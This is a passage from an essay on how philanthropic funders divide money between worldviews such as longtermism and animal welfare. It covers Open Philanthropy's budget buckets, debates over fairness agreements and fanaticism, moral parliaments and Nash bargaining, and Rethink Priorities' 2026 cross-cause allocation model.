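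With the same numbers, the agreement gives the rich person's favourite cause one share instead of ten, which halves the good done there. Everyone else's cause gets one share instead of nothing. If each person has a one in ten chance of being the rich one, each expects 1 unit of good by their own standards with the agreement and 0.2 without it.

Each person compares outcomes only in their own units, so the agreement makes sense even if there is no fact about how many hens equal one human being. But it gives no expected-value reason to a funder that already has the money, because once the rich person knows they are rich, keeping an agreement that nobody really made does less good by their own standards. A funder has a reason to keep it only if it cares about fairness for its own sake or is unsure which of the ten people it is. Karnofsky partly had that uncertainty in mind. He described the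 choice between worldviews as a choice about "which sorts of people we most identify and sympathize with", and Open Philanthropy was uncertain about it.

### Option value and wider appeal

The remaining arguments are practical, and all of them are consistent with maximizing expected value. A funder with experienced staff in many fields can expand quickly in one of them if its views change. Karnofsky thought it very possible that in ten years some worldview other than the current favourite would look much stronger than the rest.

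This argument supports many small programmes better than many large ones. According to Karnofsky, a cause benefited enormously from having one full-time person, supported by one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. Further staff usually added much less. A funder could keep that much staff capacity in farm animal welfare while spending nearly all its money on AI.

Diversifying also made Open Philanthropy useful to more donors. Working only on its best guess would mainly have helped people who shared that guess. Karnofsky hoped that working on every worldview it found compelling would let it advise anyone with broadly similar values and influence how philanthropists in general thought about giving. He also expected the press to understand an unusual funder's motives better if some of its causes were easy to sympathise with. Varied work was good for morale and recruiting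 too, although he wouldn't have diversified for that reason alone.

Backing several causes could also help Open Philanthropy learn whether its methods were sound. It thought its AI work would more likely than not have no impact, and a funder with one such cause can make excellent decisions and still never see a success. If a funder backs ten causes, each with an independent 10% chance of a big success, it has a 65% chance of at least one. If all ten failed, that would be some evidence that its methods were poor. Karnofsky admitted that ten bets is still a small number, and that his organisation's bets shared a lot of the same reasoning.

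He didn't recommend any of this to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such a donor gives too little to face strongly diminishing returns.

### From one benchmark to several buckets

In 2016 Open Philanthropy could mostly avoid hard choices between worldviews because it had enough money for every grant that looked strong by the standards of its cause area. When possible, it roughly compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people. It funded "reasonably strong" opportunities in especially promising or neglected causes, and looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere.

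The choices became harder as Open Philanthropy prepared to grow. By February 2018 it was giving between $100 million and $200 million a year (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*), and its donors wanted to give away billions in their lifetimes. That year it planned to divide the capital into "buckets" that would each follow one worldview, and three worldviews mattered most.

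| Worldview | How it judges a grant | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | By its effect on the odds of a good future for civilisation over many generations | AI risk, pandemics |
| Near-termist, human-centric | By how much it helps people over the next few decades | Malaria, poverty |
| Near-termist, animal-inclusive | By how much it helps people and animals, with significant weight on animals | Factory farming |

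Open Philanthropy decided against scoring everything on one scale mainly because the answer can depend on which unit the funder happens to pick. On the 2016 cost estimates, $100 buys either one year of human life or 10,000 hen-years. Suppose, with invented credences, that the funder thinks a hen-year is equally likely to be worth a hundredth or a millionth of a human year. Measured in human years, the 10,000 hen-years have an expected value of about 50, so helping hens looks better. But if the funder measures in hen-years, the one human year has an expected value of about 500,000, and helping people looks better.

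If the funder measures everything in human years, a hen-year is worth about 0.005 on average, so 10,000 hen-years are worth 50 times as much as one human year. If it measures everything in hen-years, a human year is worth either 100 or 1,000,000, which averages about 500,000, so one human year is worth 50 times as much as 10,000 hen-years. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations. Karnofsky found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for preferring it.

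Another reason for separate budgets was disagreement about method. Some people ignore animals in their giving because they distrust any calculation built on guesses about what it is like to be a chicken. Open Philanthropy could have estimated the probability that they are right and used it in the same sort of calculation, but this would assume that such calculations are trustworthy, which those people doubt.

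Under the plan, Open Philanthropy would "no longer have a single 'benchmark' for giving now vs. later". Staff would compare a grant with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the same bucket. An AI grant had to do more for the long-run future than the weakest longtermist grant, but staff did not have to show that it did more good than buying bed nets. This suited an organisation of specialists, since the people who knew most about AI grants usually knew little about malaria grants. It also allowed a large gap in value between the last AI dollar and the last malaria dollar to persist for years without anyone having to justify it.

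### Setting the size of each bucket

Open Philanthropy listed several considerations for setting each worldview's share of the budget but gave no formula for combining them. The first was credence, and one suggestion was to fund a worldview in proportion to the probability that the organisation would endorse it after long, careful reflection.

The second was the total value at stake. Suppose worldview A has a credence of 80% and worldview B 20%, but the opportunities under B are 1,000 times as good if B is right. Weighted by expected value, a dollar for B would be worth 250 times as much as a dollar for A, whereas splitting the budget by credence would give A four times as much money as B. Open Philanthropy expected to settle between the two.

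The third consideration, "fairness agreements", developed the idea of negotiating behind a veil. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, explained it to Robert Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. In her example, three people, one for each worldview, each receive a third of the money before they learn any relevant facts about the world. They then learn that humanity is extremely safe and that the worst threat anyone can find is an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing everybody. It would seem unfair for the longtermist to keep a full third, because before knowing the facts, the longtermist would gladly have agreed to give up money in safe worlds in return for extra money in dangerous ones.

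In practice, this means giving more to whichever worldview has surprisingly good opportunities. Open Philanthropy expected the longtermist bucket to benefit, because if its views on transformative AI were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future. Beliefs about AI therefore affected both how much money the longtermists got and how they spent it.

Cotra recognised that it is hard to decide what counts as a surprise. Factory farming causes a horrifying amount of suffering, but it isn't obvious whether someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution should have expected more or less of it. If we imagine the deal taking place when modern philanthropy began, advocates of the global poverty worldview might have wanted more of their money in the 1960s than now. If the deal takes place before anyone knows the size of the universe, the longtermist should trade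 away influence in nearly every possible universe to have more of it in the very largest. Ours may be one of the universes where the longtermist gives up influence, since it could have contained far more stars than it does.

Cotra preferred to start from what GiveWell and Open Philanthropy staff had expected in about 2010, and to give more to a cause if it had turned out better than they thought. They could also agree in advance to give the longtermist bucket more if AI risk proved larger or easier to reduce than they believed. She suggested putting perhaps a quarter of the money under fairness agreements of all kinds, and only part of that quarter would depend on the cosmic version. These choices are sensible but somewhat arbitrary, and she didn't claim any of them was decisive.

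Open Philanthropy had a related rule of thumb for "outlier opportunities", which it illustrated with a hypothetical case. A funder thinks that campaigns for hens do the equivalent of 5 human life-years of good per dollar, while the usual global health grant does 0.002. It then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would do 2 per dollar, which is 1,000 times as much as the usual health grant but less than half as much as the hen campaigns. A funder comparing all three on a single scale would choose the hen campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, and Cotra saw this as an especially easy case of a fairness agreement.

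The plan provisionally allocated at least 50% of all capital to longtermist buckets and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy also expected to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research, largely to build expertise that would be useful across worldviews. The 10% came from an intuition, widely shared on the board, that a funder backing so many speculative projects should also do a significant amount of plainly recognisable good. Karnofsky thought this share should clearly be between 1% and 50%.

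Staff were to write down their own preferred shares and discuss the differences. The donors would then make the final decision. The considerations explain why every worldview got some money, but someone who accepted all of them could still have defended a longtermist share well above or below half.

### Why the longtermist bucket didn't take everything

Cotra told Wiblin that under most reasonable ways of comparing the worldviews on one scale, all the money would go to longtermism. If people settle other star systems, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs anything a funder can do for people alive today.

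She also rejected the first of Karnofsky's 2016 arguments, at least for this choice. In her view, diminishing returns are a good reason to diversify within a worldview but rarely across worldviews. A longtermist who thinks AI is the biggest risk should still fund work on pandemics, because the last dollar spent on AI will do less good than a dollar spent on pandemics. But if the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, the longtermist's next dollar should never go to bed nets. It would be better to fund something with even a very small chance of helping the future, or to save the money until an opportunity to help the future appeared.

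Karnofsky's own returns curve supports her argument. If longtermist giving were ten orders of magnitude better, the curve would give near-termist causes less than a thousandth of a cent out of a billion dollars. A funder who wants to defend a large near-termist budget has to doubt the calculation or appeal to something other than expected value. Karnofsky doubted the calculation when he judged the worldviews to be roughly comparable in value.

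Cotra did so too, and compared this kind of reasoning to a "train to crazy town", because each step of the argument seems reasonable but the conclusions get stranger. People on the near-termist side get off before the stop where preventing extinction is all that matters. Cotra had once been more inclined to go all in on that view, but became less so after following the reasoning further. One later stop is the doomsday argument that humanity probably doesn't have long left, because otherwise we would be among the first people in a very long history, which would be a surprising coincidence. Another is the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation run by a later civilisation. She reached no firm view on either, but since she wanted to get off there, she had more sympathy for people who had got off one stop earlier.

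Her other main reason concerned Open Philanthropy itself, which was trying to show that careful, analytical philanthropy could do an unusual amount of good. If it put all its money into causes where nobody could see results for decades, that effort might look like a failure, and staff would have little chance to correct their mistakes.

Cotra also thought "near-termist" was slightly misleading, since staff on that side of the organisation cared about future generations too. They had funded Target Malaria, an ambitious project to eradicate the disease, partly because it would benefit people not yet born. They differed from the longtermists mainly in how they hoped to outperform other philanthropists. The longtermists relied on philosophy to find neglected goals, while the near-termists compared hundreds of ways to help people and did far more arithmetic. Doubt about philosophical arguments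 is a reason to keep some money away from them, but it doesn't determine how much. She guessed that her most and least longtermist colleagues would set that share within about a factor of two of each other.

By the time of the interview, Open Philanthropy was moving towards 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the value of each in its own units, then consider how speculative it was, how soon they would see results, and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Within longtermism, expanding vaccine manufacturing does well on these tests. Paying people with no track record to get machine learning degrees and attempt AI safety research does worse, because there are few experts to defer to. Staff were more comfortable with grants like this when the estimated value was higher, so the bar could vary within a single worldview.

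### Sempere's objection

Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who had criticised the Future Fund's prize, argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) that separate budgets waste money. He considered a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year. The quality of the available grants changes from year to year but the budgets don't, so the funder's choices imply one exchange rate between causes one year and a different one the next.

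Suppose an AI bucket and an animal bucket each get $10 million a year. The table shows how adding or cutting $1 million would affect what each bucket achieves. The numbers are invented, and risk reduction is in arbitrary units.

| Effect of one million dollars at the margin | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bucket | 8 units of risk reduction | 2 units of risk reduction |
| Animal bucket | 2 million hens helped | 8 million hens helped |

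A funder with a single scale of value would accept this split in the first year only if it valued 8 units of risk reduction about as much as helping 2 million hens. In the second year, it would have to value 2 units about as much as helping 8 million hens. The implied value of a unit of risk reduction has risen sixteenfold, although the funder's views haven't changed.

If $1 million moves from the animal bucket to the AI bucket in the first year and back in the second, the AI bucket gains 8 units and then loses 2. The animal bucket helps 2 million fewer hens and then 8 million more. The net gain is 6 units for the AI bucket and 6 million hens for the animal bucket, and nobody has to decide how much a hen matters. A funder with rigid budgets would miss this trade, which economists call a Pareto improvement because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

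Allowing trades would fix the example, but Sempere considered this a patch. The exchange rate would depend on how well each side bargained, and he thought a funder would probably be happier if it worked out how much it valued each outcome and tried to equalise the value of the last dollar spent across causes and years. He acknowledged that nobody could yet do this well. Estimates were fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for longtermist work. He guessed that better methods would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. Sempere worked for a research organisation that was developing such methods, so he had relevant expertise but also an interest in the recommendation.

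### The replies

One commenter on the forum copy of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* pointed out that a funder with a single worldview and a fixed annual budget would make the same mistake, so the problem has little to do with having several worldviews. The remedy is to let each bucket save money or borrow from its own future budget. In the example, the AI bucket could borrow a million dollars and the animal bucket could save a million, and each would gain the same 6 without a trade.

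This reply largely answers the criticism as it applies to the 2018 plan, which divided capital into buckets that could each be spent on its own schedule. But Open Philanthropy also wanted fairly stable yearly budgets so that its specialists could plan, and these could bring back some of the waste. Sempere had said that Open Philanthropy's scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he was criticising.

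He answered, correctly, that borrowing can't replace some worthwhile trades. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is near or far. An extra $1 million in the AI bucket does 8 units of good if AI is near and 2 if it is far, while an extra $1 million in the animal bucket helps 4 million hens in either case. Under a deal made in advance, the AI bucket receives $1 million from the animal bucket if AI is near, and the animal bucket receives $1.5 million from the AI bucket if AI is far. In expectation, the AI bucket gains 4 units of good and gives up 1.5, while the animal bucket gains help for 3 million hens and gives up help for 2 million. Saving can move money between years but not between possible worlds, so only a deal of this kind, which is essentially a fairness agreement, can capture the gain.

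The same commenter supported trades but warned about who would judge whether the conditions had been met. If people worried about AI become more alarmed every year, they may keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and promising to repay it when they calm down. The separate budget exists partly to protect farm animal work in case those people are badly wrong, so their own alarm can't be what justifies a loan. They could instead commit to concrete predictions about what would make them more or less worried, but the commenter thought this would take a lot of new intellectual work. This difficulty seriously limits trades over AI timelines in practice, since people on the two sides often disagree about what would count as evidence.

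Sempere still found shifting exchange rates unappealing. He imagined that only one koala was left alive. A funder with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on the koala, even though the same money could do a great deal for people. Another commenter replied that this is a reason to define buckets by worldview instead of by cause. Someone with an animal-inclusive worldview also cares about people, and would move the money to them once there was little left to do for animals. Open Philanthropy had an animal-inclusive bucket and no animals-only bucket, so it would probably have spent nothing on the koala.

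The deeper disagreement was about whether a funder has a single scale of value. One defence was that worldview diversification combines the preferences of several agents, and a fair way of combining them need not maximise any one quantity. Sempere objected that Open Philanthropy's money came from one man, who would presumably not want to pass up improvements. (The foundation in fact belongs to both Tuna and Moskovitz.) He suspected that the scheme as practised was closer to a historical accident. A commenter responded that one person can have several parts, or subscribe to several worldviews, and that dividing a budget was a good approximation of how the commenter himself would choose. Sempere thought people could estimate their own values by reflection, much as they estimate probabilities.

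If Sempere is right about a particular donor, separate budgets are a crude substitute for working out what the donor wants. But reflection may not settle the matter, and then an exchange rate reached through reflection may be as arbitrary as one reached through bargaining. Either way, his argument against passing up mutual gains still holds, because someone torn between two sets of values has no reason to do worse by both. The later essay *The train to crazy town* defends diversification more cautiously. It argues that maximising expected value across moral theories may suit ideal agents but is too risky for ordinary people, who would do better to give each worldview resources roughly in proportion to its credibility.

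### Conditioning inside a bucket

When a funder splits its budget between worldviews, the staff choosing grants from each bucket still act on one worldview. Staff spending the animal-inclusive bucket, for example, fund whatever would be best if animals matter a great deal. They leave doubts about that assumption to whoever set the bucket's size.

Longtermism doesn't specify when transformative AI will arrive, so staff allocating the longtermist budget could still weigh several timelines or plan for a single one. Worldview diversification therefore can't settle whether Yudkowsky or Shlegeris was right about the AI grants.

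It also gave Open Philanthropy little protection against a mistaken timeline. None of the main buckets was reserved for the possibility that AI would come soon. Suppose everyone choosing longtermist grants had wrongly ruled out that possibility. The animal and health budgets would have limited how much money the mistake affected, but they wouldn't have paid for any emergency AI projects.

AI timelines also mattered for the size of the buckets. Cotra said that in 2018 and early 2019 Open Philanthropy was deciding which worldviews and causes would get most of its planned growth. She began her report because timelines felt like "basically the most urgent" of the factual questions that could change that decision.

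## Moral parliaments, bargaining and expected choiceworthiness applied to a giving portfolio

Open Philanthropy listed what should affect the size of each bucket but had no formula for combining those considerations. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have proposed several. Each formula takes a set of moral views, with a credence in each, and returns a single decision. In the small portfolio below, AI safety's share of the money can range from 0% to 100% depending on the formula, with the same credences and scores.

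### Three worldviews, three options and four rules

A funder has 100 units of money to divide between bed nets, hen welfare campaigns and AI safety research. One of its worldviews counts only people alive now, a second counts only animals, and a third counts only the long-run future. The credences and scores in this example are invented.

| Good done per unit of money | Credence | Bed nets | Hen campaigns | AI safety |
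|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Animals | 0.20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Long-run future | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each view has its own scale, on which its best option scores 10 and its worst 0. Returns are constant. AI safety scores 5 for present people because an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today.

Under the favourite-theory rule, the funder acts only on the view it considers most probable. Here that is the present-people view, so all the money goes to bed nets.

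Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports an option. Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies expected-value weighting to moral views. AI safety gets 0.45 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 = 5.75 per unit, bed nets get 4.5 and hen campaigns get 2, so all the money goes to AI safety. This result assumes that 10 points are worth the same on every view. If the animal view's scores were three times as high, hen campaigns would get all the money, and if the long-run view's scores were 40% lower, bed nets would get it.

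The moral parliament, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, gives each worldview delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it. Here 45 delegates represent present people, 20 represent animals and 35 represent the long-run future. The delegates then vote under a system the funder has to choose.

If each delegate votes for one option, bed nets win with 45 votes. Under ranked-choice voting, the option with the fewest first-place votes drops out and its supporters' next choices count instead. Hen campaigns drop out first, and the 20 delegates who backed them score both remaining options at zero. If those delegates have even a faint preference for one of the two, that preference decides where the whole budget goes. AI safety wins under a Borda count, a method Will MacAskill has defended, in which an option earns points for every option a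 delegate ranks below it and loses points for every one ranked above.

Delegates can also vote on whole plans. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has delegates approve any plan that gives them at least a set fraction of what their ideal plan would, 80% by default. At 80%, no plan in the example satisfies two groups at once, so the winning plans get only the 45 votes of the present-people delegates, and many plans tie. With a threshold of two thirds, a plan with 33 units for bed nets and 67 for AI safety gets 80 votes. At 40%, all the delegates approve of a plan with 20 units for bed nets and 40 for each of the others. Hen campaigns then get a share twice the animal view's credence, because the number of delegates each view has doesn't matter once they all approve of a plan.

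### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply to moral views a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations between people. Imagine that the delegates have to agree on a plan $a$. Let $p_i$ be the credence in view $i$, $u_i(a)$ the plan's score on that view, and $d_i$ the score the view would get if the delegates failed to agree. The set of these scores is the disagreement point. Among the plans that leave no view below its $d_i$, the funder picks the one with the largest

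$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

The credences are exponents, so a view with more credence has more pull. Multiplying one view's scores by 1,000 multiplies every plan's product by the same number, so the best plan doesn't change and the funder needs no common scale. (Rethink Priorities writes in its guide that the problem of comparing scales arises here too, which seems to be a mistake.)

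The funder still has to choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining breaks down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt stress that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each view, doing nothing, and giving control of the whole budget to one view picked at random, with each view's probability equal to the funder's credence in it.

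If the funder would spend nothing should talks fail, every $d_i$ is zero and the best plan gives 10 units to bed nets, 20 to hen campaigns and 70 to AI safety. AI safety's share is twice the credence in the long-run view because it is the only option that does good according to two of the views.

Suppose that if talks fail, each view's delegates control a share of the budget equal to the credence in that view. Bed nets then get 45 units, hen campaigns 20 and AI safety 35, and the delegates have no reason to renegotiate because any other division would leave at least one group worse off. The present-people delegates' total score rises from 450 to 625, because they can now refuse to pay for AI safety and buy bed nets on their own. If failed talks instead led to one view being picked at random to control the whole budget, the delegates would reach the same plan, but only because returns are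 constant. With diminishing returns, every group would prefer a divided budget to that gamble, so they would have something to negotiate.

Finally, suppose the funder follows the favourite theory if talks fail. The present-people delegates would then get everything they want without a deal, so they would turn down any other plan.

| Rule | Bed nets | Hen campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
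| Expected choiceworthiness | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Parliament, delegates accept two thirds of their ideal | 33 | 0 | 67 |
| Parliament, delegates accept 40% of their ideal | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Bargaining, no money spent if talks fail | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Bargaining, each view spends its share if talks fail | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Bargaining, favourite theory decides if talks fail | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Bargaining changes giving most when every side would be worse off acting alone. Rethink Priorities borrows an example from Toby Ord in which one person plans to give to a gun rights group and another to a gun control group. Their gifts would cancel out, so both do better by giving to Oxfam instead, even if neither thinks very highly of it. Worldviews that favour work on malaria, hen welfare and AI safety mostly don't undo each other's efforts. Rethink Priorities therefore expects few compromises between them.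 As a rule of thumb, it expects them only on projects that each side rates at least half as highly as its own favourite.

### Fanaticism

Suppose the funder's credence in the long-run view falls to 0.1%, with 79.9% on present people and 20% on animals, and the long-run scores are 400 times as high as in the table. A funder that maximises expected choiceworthiness would still give all its money to AI safety. A factor of 400 is far smaller than the differences in scale that Cotra discussed. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a view that the funder thinks is almost certainly false determines the whole allocation when the stakes on that view are large enough.

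*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right, and there is an even chance that four people are in the room on the left. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of absolute duties that scores going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in the theory that favours going left.

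Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the greatest possible degree. A theory can determine the choice however low its credence, if the scores it assigns are large enough. Choosing the option with the best worst-case score doesn't avoid this problem, because that rule ignores credences.

It isn't obvious that a funder should always avoid fanaticism. Someone almost certain that only consequences matter may still be right to hesitate before killing one person to save two, in case killing is as wrong as other theories imply. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also cite an argument by Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund's prize, that any rule which avoids fanaticism must sometimes be timid, meaning that it rules out accepting a slightly lower chance of success in return for an arbitrarily larger gain.

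### What the more resistant rules give up

The favourite-theory rule avoids fanaticism because it ignores stakes. A funder who follows it, with 51% credence that A is slightly better than B and 49% credence that A is enormously worse, will choose A. As with timelines, the result depends on how the funder divides the possibilities. Splitting the present-people view into two roughly equal versions would make the long-run view the favourite. The parliament and the bargaining formula avoid this problem, because two versions that agree about the options together get the same number of seats, or the same exponent, as the undivided view.

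Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by their credence-weighted median score. They prove that this rule is never fanatical, and under it their robot goes to the left-hand room. With only two theories, though, the median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the rule ignores stakes, as the favourite-theory rule does. They also propose discarding the most extreme scores and averaging the rest, which keeps some sensitivity to stakes but only partly protects against fanaticism.

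Approval voting resists fanaticism because each delegate can approve a plan only once, however much value they assign to it. For the same reason, a plan that 50% of delegates find acceptable beats one that only 45% approve of, even if that 45% think it is by far the best.

Bargaining usually resists fanaticism as well. With 0.1% credence in the long-run view, AI safety gets 0.1 of the 100 units if each view can spend its own share, and 0.2 units if failed talks mean no spending. Those figures stay the same however large the long-run scores are. But fanaticism can return if the disagreement point is much worse for one view than for the other. Suppose a view with 99% credence and a view with 1% credence prefer opposite options, each by 10 points. If talks fail, delegates for the 99% view end up 2,000 points below their less preferred option, while delegates for the 1% view do as well as under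 theirs. The formula then picks the 1% view's option, because delegates for the 99% view gain at least 2,000 points from either option and the extra 10 hardly matter to them.

The bargaining formula also gives different answers depending on whether the funder makes decisions separately or together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to the donation and a common-sense theory that gives most weight to not killing. If she bargains over each decision separately, she flips a coin for each, and both theories score 0 on average. If she bargains over both together, she funds extinction risk work and kills nobody, and both theories score 9 out of a possible 10.

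A foundation that settled its AI budget in one meeting and its animal budget in another could lose out in the same way. Bargaining over every decision at once would avoid this, but it would be impractical. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem, provided every theory treats the decisions as separate.

Another objection is that, when returns are constant, a funder using the bargaining formula is just as happy to hold a draw in which bed nets have a 45% chance of getting all the money as to give them 45% of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be content with the draw. If they are right, the bargaining case for splitting differs from donors' own reason for it.

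Bargaining and expected choiceworthiness share one weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker unsure whether all animals matter or only humans do. The table gives their scores.

| Application | All species matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

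Nobody would fund the rat experiments, because cash transfers are better on both views, but including the application can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose the grantmaker has equal credence in each view and scales the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both. Adding the rat application then moves the highest expected score from disease eradication to cash transfers, because its score of −50 stretches the range on the all-species view and so shrinks the scaled differences between the other options. Bargaining makes the same switch if the disagreement point is the worst available score on each view. The remedy in both cases is to set the scale, or the disagreement point, using only applications that no other application beats on both views.

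Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, and say that fanaticism is the best reason to disagree. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining. One of them, Michael Plant, had earlier explored it in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), where each view receives resources in proportion to its credence before negotiations begin. These initial shares largely determine the result when few deals are available, as the 45, 20 and 35 split shows, so defenders of bargaining need a separate argument for making the shares proportional.

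### Rethink Priorities' parliament

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduced software that lets donors run these rules themselves. Rethink Priorities built it alongside another tool for assembling a giving portfolio. Users describe a worldview by its attitude to risk and by how much weight it puts on different kinds of beneficiary, present or future individuals, creating good or preventing harm, and values such as pleasure or justice. They then assign seats to worldviews and choose among 19 hypothetical projects, each with a scale (roughly, how much good it would do if it succeeded) and chances of failing or backfiring.

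Rethink Priorities filled one parliament using a 2019 survey of effective altruists, in which about two thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. The favourite-theory rule favoured the catastrophic-risk projects. Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, while ranked-choice voting gave all of it to shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across causes, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects. Bargaining spread it most widely, with almost the same result as letting each view spend its own share. This is expected because the tool uses those shares as the disagreement point and the delegates rarely reached a deal.

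Factual assumptions mattered about as much as the choice of decision rule. The hypothetical Cassandra Fund raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. At its default scale, more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities raised the scale tenfold, expected choiceworthiness and bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. Some delegates cared only about people alive now, so a more valuable future gave them no new reason to approve.

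These results are better evidence about the rules than about the causes. Rethink Priorities designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews, and chose default scales that made each worldview's ranking look intuitively right. Its staff also struggled to agree on the settings, even though little depended on them.

### The 2026 cross-cause model

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing funds in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. The model behind it uses estimates for real funds, and a quiz called the Donor Compass lets donors enter their own assumptions. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples that change one assumption at a time.

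The examples start with a worldview that has 10 million dollars to give and values only humans, including those in the far future. Its "upside-sceptical" version has the same values but discounts the best outcomes in each fund's simulated results. It gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then gradually reduces the weight to zero at the 99.9th.

| Credence in the risk-neutral version | Credence in the upside-sceptical version | Rule | Recommendation |
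|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | None needed | All to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund |
| 0% | 100% | None needed | All to GiveWell |
| 20% | 80% | Each version spends its share | 80% to GiveWell, 20% to Sentinel Bio |
| 20% | 80% | Expected choiceworthiness | All to Sentinel Bio |

A change in attitude to risk therefore moves the whole budget, even though the same individuals' welfare counts. On the risk-neutral version, Sentinel Bio scores about $1.12\times10^{31}$ and GiveWell about 20,000. On the sceptical version, GiveWell's score barely changes, but Sentinel Bio's falls to about $-5.2\times10^{29}$. Nearly all of Sentinel Bio's expected value came from a few extreme simulations, and in the rest it does slight harm on balance.

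The last row of the table seems to involve more than the fanaticism Rethink Priorities describes, in which astronomical scores on one side swamp scores in the tens of thousands on the other. In its own figures, Sentinel Bio's score is also astronomical on the sceptical version, but negative. If credence in the risk-neutral version fell below about 4.4%, Sentinel Bio's expected score would turn negative and GiveWell would get everything. The AI fund scores $1.1\times10^{30}$ on the risk-neutral version and $-2.7\times10^{31}$ on the sceptical one, so a funder would need about 96% credence in the risk-neutral version for the fund's expected score to be positive. None of the published examples gives the AI fund any money, even with a budget of 100 million dollars. These are illustrations based on the model's data from March 2026, but they show how much the case for AI grants can depend on the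 treatment of extreme outcomes.

In the most varied example, worldviews focused on the long-run future have 45% of the credence, those focused on animals have 40%, and a sceptical human-focused worldview has 15%. If each group spends its share of 100 million dollars, biosecurity gets 27 million, nuclear risk 18 million, animal welfare 40 million and GiveWell 15 million. As in the invented portfolio, the allocation under this rule mostly matches the funder's initial credences.

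At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund applied nine rules to 14 worldviews and took a weighted average of the resulting allocations. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version with six rules, each weighted by the organisation's credence in it, and recommends that no rule get more than 50%. Averaging in this way is proportional budget splitting applied to rules instead of worldviews. It limits the damage that fanaticism can do through expected choiceworthiness, because that rule determines only part of the allocation. But someone who doubts proportional splitting between worldviews has the same reasons to doubt it between rules.

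The later version also separates the probability that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does. For a risk-neutral donor, a 50% chance that chickens matter fully is equivalent to certainty that they matter half as much. For a risk-averse donor the two are different, because the first carries a 50% chance that helping chickens achieves nothing.

A reader at the launch doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon make today's projects irrelevant. Rethink Priorities replied that it had already cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of all the non-AI funds by 40% to allow for AI. It based that figure on informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. Raising the cut to 90% made little difference to animal welfare's share and gave AI only a little more money. It also reduced the total for catastrophic risks, because the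 cut applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

Rethink Priorities attributed this to how risk attitudes, diminishing returns and the rules for combining worldviews interact. Under a worldview averse to long shots, AI safety does not become the preferred option just because the other options have become less effective. The later version lets users set a separate AI adjustment for each fund, and an adjustment can now raise a fund's estimated effectiveness as well as lower it.

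Rethink Priorities' fund had given out just over $700,000 by the time of *Cross-Cause Fund*, an update on its first distribution. The published allocation assumes a budget of $200 million. Several of the recipient funds have also given grants to Rethink Priorities, which discloses this and says it estimates their cost-effectiveness independently.

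## When to spend if the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain

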